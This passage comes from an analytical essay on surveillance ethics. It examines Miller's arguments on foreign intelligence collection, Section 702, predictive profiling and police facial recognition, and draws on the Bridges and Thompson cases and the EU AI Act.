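Withholding intelligence is a better penalty, and allies already use it. CIPS's *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026), from a policy research centre in Ottawa, notes that Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on the Caribbean with the United States in 2025 for fear the US military was using it illegally. Daily cooperation among the five agencies has otherwise continued despite their governments' quarrels. This is mildly encouraging for Miller, since it suggests that one partner can penalise another without destroying the alliance. But governments that distrust one another this much are unlikely to accept new limits on their spying soon.

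American law may move towards his proposal by accident. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. Collection continues under a one-year approval that the court reportedly gave in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The engineer in Munich would then have roughly the protection Miller wants for her, at least where the NSA needs an order under FISA to get her data.

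Few people in Congress seem to want this outcome. Supporters hope to revive the programme before the new Congress sits, possibly through the annual defence bill, a plan that Baratta (2026) criticises in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The plan was still unsettled on 18 November. Two Republican Senate committee chairmen have also asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Opponents want the agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that, under their proposal, the agencies could still search foreigners' data without a warrant. Both camps therefore accept the inequality that Miller objects to.

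### Officials and private citizens in authoritarian states

Miller does not expect authoritarian states to join such an agreement, because they do not respect privacy even at home. Where such a state supports international terrorism or carries out hostile covert operations, he sees few, if any, constraints on spying on it for national security. He names China and North Korea, and in 2024 adds Russia. But he allows such spying only on the government and its security agencies. Private citizens keep their right to privacy, "perhaps all the more so" because their own governments routinely violate it. Miller wants these citizens to be justified in believing that democracies rarely violate their privacy, even if those democracies routinely spy on their government.

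Bulk collection can hardly respect this separation between officials and private citizens. If an agency copies the traffic on a cable from a Chinese city, most of what it gets will come from people with no role in government. It can do better by targeting ministries' networks and known officers' phones, but that is no longer bulk collection. Even then, it would collect some private citizens' messages, since officials correspond with their families and members of the public.

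Miller answers a related objection, that it may be impossible to tell whether a company such as Huawei is private or part of the Chinese security apparatus. He replies that Huawei is a company, not a private citizen, and that an employee whom the government forces to spy is no longer merely a private citizen, because he is functioning as a spy. This is a reasonable way to classify people once the facts are known, but an agency that collects data in bulk takes everyone's data before it knows who the spies are, and it may never find out.

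Miller demands a "stringent" principle of discrimination for private citizens in authoritarian states, which is more naturally read as ruling out bulk collection there. He could reply that a database on a foreign population might still be justified if it were necessary and proportionate, as he allows for databases at home. But it is hard to see what "stringent" adds if an agency may store the records of all private citizens. Without bulk collection, agencies could still spy on officials and on particular people they have reason to suspect. Such suspects matter for counter-terrorism because a bomb-maker abroad is usually a private citizen.

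Miller's requirement about what citizens are justified in believing is also hard to meet. A woman in Shanghai cannot observe what the NSA collects, and her own government has reason to exaggerate it. She could have good grounds for trusting the NSA only if it published its rules and an outside body confirmed that the agency followed them. Knowing that there were 349,823 targets would not help her much unless she also knew how many were officials.

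### What a state owes to people who are not its citizens

Miller's appeal to human rights is in tension with his claim that governments have special duties to their own citizens. He thinks these duties might justify agencies in applying the principles of discrimination, necessity and proportionality more permissively abroad. If so, a defender of Section 702 could accept that a German has a right to privacy but argue that the US government may justifiably give it less weight than an American's.

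The inference from special duties is weak. Parents should feed their own children before other people's, but this does not entitle them to take another child's food. Similarly, the American government may spend more on protecting Americans than on protecting Germans, but it does not follow that it may intrude on Germans more readily. Miller's 2009 view that a state may not sacrifice innocent foreigners to save its own citizens also counts against the inference, although it concerns lives rather than privacy. Miller hedges the inference with a "perhaps" and a "might", and he does not explain how to reconcile it with his criticism of the American law. Henschke and Walsh come closer to equal treatment in the opening chapter of the book with Henschke and colleagues, where they write that if a democracy rests its authority on rights that all humans have, its principles would apply to people regardless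 of citizenship.

A better argument for treating foreigners somewhat differently is that a state usually has less power over them. Much of Miller's case against domestic surveillance is that it gives the state too much power over its citizens. The NSA has less power over a teacher in Lyon than the French state does, because it cannot tax her, arrest her at home or interfere with her vote as easily. The harm of holding her records may therefore be smaller, but it is not zero. Section 702 allowed agencies to search the data when vetting foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, and an agency can pass what it finds to her own government. The argument supports a lower standard of evidence for foreigners in some cases, but not dropping the requirement of suspicion altogether.

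### National security and national interest

All of these permissions depend on the purpose of the spying. Miller takes national security to concern serious threats to the state itself or to one of its fundamental political, military or criminal justice institutions. National interest is much broader, and could be used to justify a state enriching itself by seizing a neighbour's territory or enslaving a population. He criticises the 2017 US National Security Strategy for blurring the two by making American prosperity one of its aims.

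The difference is clear in these cases and in his example of stealing secrets to gain an advantage in the arms market. It is much less clear when an agency spies on a foreign chip maker. The purpose is security if the agency wants to know whether the chips in its own country's missiles contain a back door, and commercial if it passes the designs to a domestic competitor. But an official could describe the purpose as either if the agency wants to know whether the foreign firm will dominate the market in ten years and leave the country dependent on a rival.

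Miller acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he mentions China's cyber-theft and the blurred line between political and economic interests, but he leaves it aside for lack of space. The 2024 chapter has the same footnote. In 2021 he also justifies American and allied espionage as a defence of "legitimate national interests", although his principle required him to say national security. The 2024 chapter mentions both national interests and national security.

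Lubin recognises national security and the promotion of international stability and cooperation as legitimate grounds for peacetime spying, and treats spying for any other purpose as an abuse of the right to spy. The second ground would cover checking that two other countries are complying with an arms treaty, which Miller's definition might exclude. But it widens the range of permitted spying and does little to clarify the limits. A more practical test would require an agency to record, before it collects anything, which threat it is investigating and which institution is in danger. An independent body could then reject a request that names only a commercial benefit.

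Counter-terrorism passes such a test more easily than most spying, but the records remain after the inquiry ends. Miller himself observes that it is easy to argue that intelligence gathered for one security purpose can be used for another. An agency that collected a foreign bank's records to trace payments to a terrorist group would still have them when its government next negotiated a trade agreement with the bank's home country.

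## Predictive profiling and facial recognition

An agency that keeps records after an inquiry ends can use them to look for new suspects as well as to check on known ones. For example, it can work out what past offenders had in common and search for people like them. In *Machine Learning, Ethics and Law*, Miller (2019) argues that police in a liberal democracy should not monitor ordinary citizens on this basis, even if they obtained the data legitimately.

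### Profiling to solve a crime and profiling to prevent one

Offender profiling means inferring from shared characteristics who has committed, or might commit, a type of crime. Sometimes the police start with a crime. For example, if an unknown man has raped three women, detectives can use his methods and what they know of similar offenders to describe what he is probably like, then look for someone who fits.

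Predictive profiling starts from a type of offender rather than a particular crime under investigation. In Miller's example, an internal affairs unit finds that corrupt police officers tend to have many complaints against them, gambling habits, money problems, criminal associates and jobs in drug enforcement. It then monitors the officers who fit this description.

Machine learning can refine both sorts of profile by adding characteristics that no analyst thought of. Miller's lecture slides *Machine Learning, Morality and Law* use the example of a spam filter. A programmer can write a rule that discards any email containing "lottery winner". With machine learning, the filter can also learn from past spam that "Nigeria" is a warning sign, and extend the rule to cover it. In police work, the added characteristics may make no intuitive sense even after someone has pointed them out.

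The technique needs many past cases, so it suits burglary and car theft better than murder or terrorism. Because terrorists are rare, a profile of them is also hard to test. If a profile picks out 27 of 30 known terrorists, its measured success rate is 90 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 73 and 98 per cent. The authorities also caught all 30 of these terrorists, who may differ from those still at large.

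### Why fitting a profile is not enough

Miller assumes for the sake of argument that the police have a legitimate purpose and that their data are either public or properly anonymised. Even then, he thinks they may monitor a citizen only if they know that someone has committed, is planning or is about to commit a crime, and reasonably suspect that this citizen is that person. The crime must be specific, such as a recent spate of burglaries in one area, and a general wish to reduce burglary is not enough. So the police may not monitor a man merely because he resembles past burglars.

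Anonymity protects privacy less than it seems to. Police can build a profile from anonymous records, but they must identify the people who fit it to monitor them.

Two of Miller's qualifications weaken the rule. He says that having had the ability and opportunity to commit a known crime might amount to reasonable suspicion, a standard that could cover everyone who was near a house on the evening it was burgled. He also says that predictive monitoring would "at the very least" need citizens' democratic consent. This is an odd condition for an individual right, since the people who fit a profile are usually a minority and the majority could outvote them.

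Police officers may be an exception. They hold a position of trust, can arrest people and use lethal force, and chose the job freely. Miller and Bossomaier (2024), in *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, add that people who join a force that monitors its officers presumably find the monitoring tolerable. The same reasoning would seem to cover prison guards and intelligence officers. It does not extend to ordinary citizens, who lack these powers and did not choose to become citizens.

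In their 2024 book, Miller and Bossomaier test the rule on LASER, a programme the Los Angeles police ran from 2011 to 2019. Officers identified "chronic offenders" from gang membership, violent offences and arrests with a handgun, offered them help, and let them know the police were watching. Miller and Bossomaier see no moral problem in analysing data on people with convictions for violence. They would object to giving the same attention to a hypothetical John Smith, who has no record but lives in a violent neighbourhood and knows some gang members. The real programme did not keep to this distinction, and the police dropped it partly because officers had unfairly targeted some residents, including people with no previous arrests.

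### Schauer and the airport search

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends profiling because he thinks nobody can do without generalisations. Susser (2021) explains in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption* that Schauer thinks even a judgement about one individual usually rests on experience of similar people. On this view, most racial profiling is wrong because the statistics behind it are false.

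Schauer's test case is Andrew Sokolow, whom federal agents stopped at Honolulu airport in 1984. Sokolow had paid $2,100 in cash for tickets, flown to Miami for only 48 hours, checked no luggage and looked nervous, and his name did not match the listing for the phone number he had given. The agents found cocaine in his bag. He argued that fitting the profile of a drug courier did not amount to reasonable suspicion, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1989. Schauer concludes that profiling is inevitable and "largely unobjectionable".

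Miller replied in 2019 that police may not know why a machine-learned profile picks someone out, that profiling can entrench racism and turn communities against the police, and that Schauer misunderstands discretionary judgement. Such judgement deals with the particular case, as when an officer rules out a man who fits the profile but has a solid alibi. This last objection is weak because Schauer could accept the alibi, since trusting it also depends on generalisations about witnesses and how fast people can travel.

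A better reply comes from the ruling, which Miller and Bossomaier report more exactly than Miller had in 2019. The court held that the facts that made Sokolow fit the profile were enough, and most of those were things he had just done. It did not hold that fitting a profile is enough. Miller can therefore accept the search without accepting predictive profiling. The court also required agents to state the factors behind their suspicion, which an officer who has only an unexplained score cannot do.

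### Which objections would survive better software?

Miller limited the 2019 paper to existing techniques and acknowledged that others might see the faults of those techniques as temporary. Opacity is the most obvious candidate for a temporary fault. The lecture slides suggest that users of legal predictions should know which properties counted, how much weight each had, and in what share of past cases they determined the outcome. A simple points system could already meet this standard. Today's language models can give reasons for flagging someone, but the reasons may not match the process that produced the flag.

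Scarce data is a harder problem to solve. Software can make better use of a few cases, but there are still few terrorists to test a profile on, and those at large can still change their methods.

The rule against monitoring people without suspicion would apply even if the profile were a detective's paper checklist or everyone understood how it worked. Miller and Bossomaier obscure this with their example of a man whom the police monitor for violent assaults because he wears size fourteen shoes and likes strawberry ice cream. They concede that he may be much more likely than most people to be violent, but deny that this amounts to reasonable suspicion, because neither trait causes violence or suggests a motive, ability or intention. The correlation could at most count as intelligence that justifies looking further without intruding on his privacy.

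This argument would fail against a profile built on traits with a rational connection to the crime. Miller and Bossomaier themselves say martial arts training has such a connection to assault, yet nobody should monitor a karate teacher for it. The 2019 argument explains this better, because no crime is under investigation. It would be seriously weakened only if most of the people a profile flagged were planning attacks, and terrorism profiles are far from that accurate because of the false-alarm problem.

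Susser would restrict these tools more than Miller would. Miller allows that past crimes can sometimes justify suspicion, whereas Susser objects to marking people as dangerous because of their history. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of people likely to be involved in violence. Some were on it because they had been victims of crime, and 13 per cent had never been charged with a violent offence. Officers visited people on the list to warn them that they were under extra scrutiny. Susser argues that the police either treat these people as machines whose behaviour is fixed, or knowingly sacrifice their interests to public safety.

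The charge that predictive profiling treats people as machines seems overstated, since one can think a man likely to reoffend and still believe the choice is his. The complaint that it sacrifices his interests is stronger when the police coerce him because of the prediction. Susser's remedy is to give the tools to social workers, who would see a person on the list as someone to help. That would change what a visit means, but the police would soon ask the social services department for its list of likely criminals.

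### Where facial recognition becomes unacceptable

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a template of its features and compares that template with stored ones. Live facial recognition does this with passers-by on camera, usually to find people the police already want and have put on a watch list. It could also help police follow people identified by profiling.

Smith and Miller defend watch lists. They argue that if police may use street cameras to identify people who committed crimes in that street, they may presumably also use them to identify people who committed, or are suspected of, serious crimes elsewhere, such as terrorism. Software that compares the faces with a watch list does this faster. Smith and Miller would also let police search passport and licence photographs to investigate a murder, under proper controls, but not to identify protesters at a political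 rally.

They also rule out using billions of social media images against minor offences. The American company Clearview AI had collected more than three billion images of faces from the internet by 2020 without asking the people pictured. A user uploads a photograph of a stranger and gets matching pictures with links to their source websites. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*, the company reportedly told investors that 3,100 police departments use its tools. Miller and Bossomaier point out that criminals could use the product to expose an undercover officer from a police college graduation photo.

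Neither text makes clear whether the police may use Clearview to find a murderer. Much also depends on which crimes count as serious. The 2024 book adopts a definition from New South Wales law, under which a serious crime is an offence punishable by three or more years in prison. Theft carries up to seven years in England, so even petty theft there would count as serious, although both texts would protect petty thieves from intrusive surveillance.

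### The Bridges case

Smith and Miller discuss the case of Ed Bridges. South Wales Police scanned his face twice in Cardiff with a camera on a van, although he was not on a watch list. In 2019 the High Court accepted that this interfered with his privacy but found it justified. The court considered the method no more intrusive than ordinary street cameras and thought existing law and police policies were sufficient.

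Their article, published in April 2021, omits the appeal that Bridges had won in August 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the police had too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. The list could include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of suspicion. The court also found that the force had not adequately assessed the effects on data protection or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

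This supports Smith and Miller's demand for clear rules, but another part of the judgment goes against them. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were disproportionate, and said that a negligible effect on one person does not matter more because others are affected too. Miller's appeal to the aggregate privacy of the citizenry relies on the opposite view. The case also tests the line about protesters, since one scan took place while Bridges was demonstrating outside an arms fair. The police were looking for people on their list rather than trying to identify the demonstrators, but someone deciding whether to attend might still worry about being scanned.

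### How limited powers spread

Smith and Miller warn that emergency powers spread: a measure against terrorism becomes part of an endless "war" on terrorism, then on serious crime, then on crime in general. They also warn of function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. In New South Wales, the government made driving licence photographs searchable by facial recognition in 2009. In 2015 it let police and the domestic intelligence agency obtain the photographs without a warrant, through a regulation that the public never debated.

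Miller also warns that the presumption against monitoring citizens will gradually erode. Facial recognition combined with predictive profiling would let the police follow people merely because they fit a profile.

In *Policing with Big Data*, Sorell is much less worried about reuse. He thinks the police should obviously use footage from a petrol station's cameras if it shows where a murder victim was last seen, even though the cameras were installed to catch drivers who leave without paying. He would allow this for burglary too, because burglaries are so common. He sees nothing wrong in principle with a DNA database of the whole population, in a country with fair laws and trials. Nobody would become a suspect without a match, and a failed match could clear an innocent person. Miller and Bossomaier reject any universal database that compels people to give DNA.

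Sorell is right that reuse is often harmless, and Smith and Miller object only to reuse without a proper justification. But his defence of DNA matching does not carry over easily to live facial recognition. The DNA people leave behind is rarely collected, whereas a network of cameras could record where they go every day. Sorell himself distrusts software that claims to predict crime and biometric methods that produce many false matches.

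### Conditions, and British practice

Smith and Miller require a specific purpose for facial recognition and evidence that it works for that purpose. They also hold that citizens should know about the system and have consented to it after public debate, and that it should be based in legislation and open to judicial review. Miller and Bossomaier are firmer and would prohibit police use unless it is proportionate, minimal, accountable, and either necessary or otherwise justified. They expect proportionality to be difficult to show.

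Consent is the least clear of these conditions. People who need a passport can hardly refuse to be photographed, and according to the 2024 book, consent to a company's data collection is not genuine if people must give it to get an essential service and have no alternative. When the state collects the data, Smith and Miller presumably mean consent through elections and parliament, which makes legislation the condition that matters most.

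Britain expanded live facial recognition without an Act of Parliament specifically authorising it. According to Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), ten police forces own and regularly use the technology. INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, reports in *facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that permanent cameras went live in Croydon in October 2025 and that watch lists have included children as young as 12. The government's consultation on a legal framework ran until February 2026.

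The High Court has reviewed police use of live facial recognition, but only narrowly. Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, challenged London's Metropolitan Police after its cameras misidentified him and officers stopped and questioned him. He lost in April 2026. Page describes the issue in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* as whether the force's policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* that the judges considered only the legal issues put to them. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the practice would satisfy Miller.

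Facial recognition has led to a substantial number of arrests. Gikay (2026), who opposes bans on the technology, cites a Metropolitan Police report of more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year. INCLO says the force deployed it 231 times and scanned about 4 million faces in a year. The two figures may cover slightly different periods, but they suggest more than 4,000 scans per arrest. Whether that is proportionate depends largely on what the arrested people had done and what happens to the other scans.

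### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, comes close to Miller's rule on profiling. It forbids using AI to predict, solely from a profile or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban is narrower than Miller's rule because it applies only to AI, so a detective could still make the same kind of prediction using a paper checklist.

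The Act is mostly stricter than Smith and Miller on facial recognition. It bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or camera footage to build databases, however serious the crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes punishable by at least four years in prison. National law must permit this use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each case beforehand. Permanent cameras that check every passer-by against a long general watch list would be hard to fit within these limits.

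But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for national security. The ban therefore stops a police force from searching for likely terrorists by profile alone, but it may not stop an intelligence agency from doing the same. Miller's rule, as it applies to citizens at home, has no such exemption.
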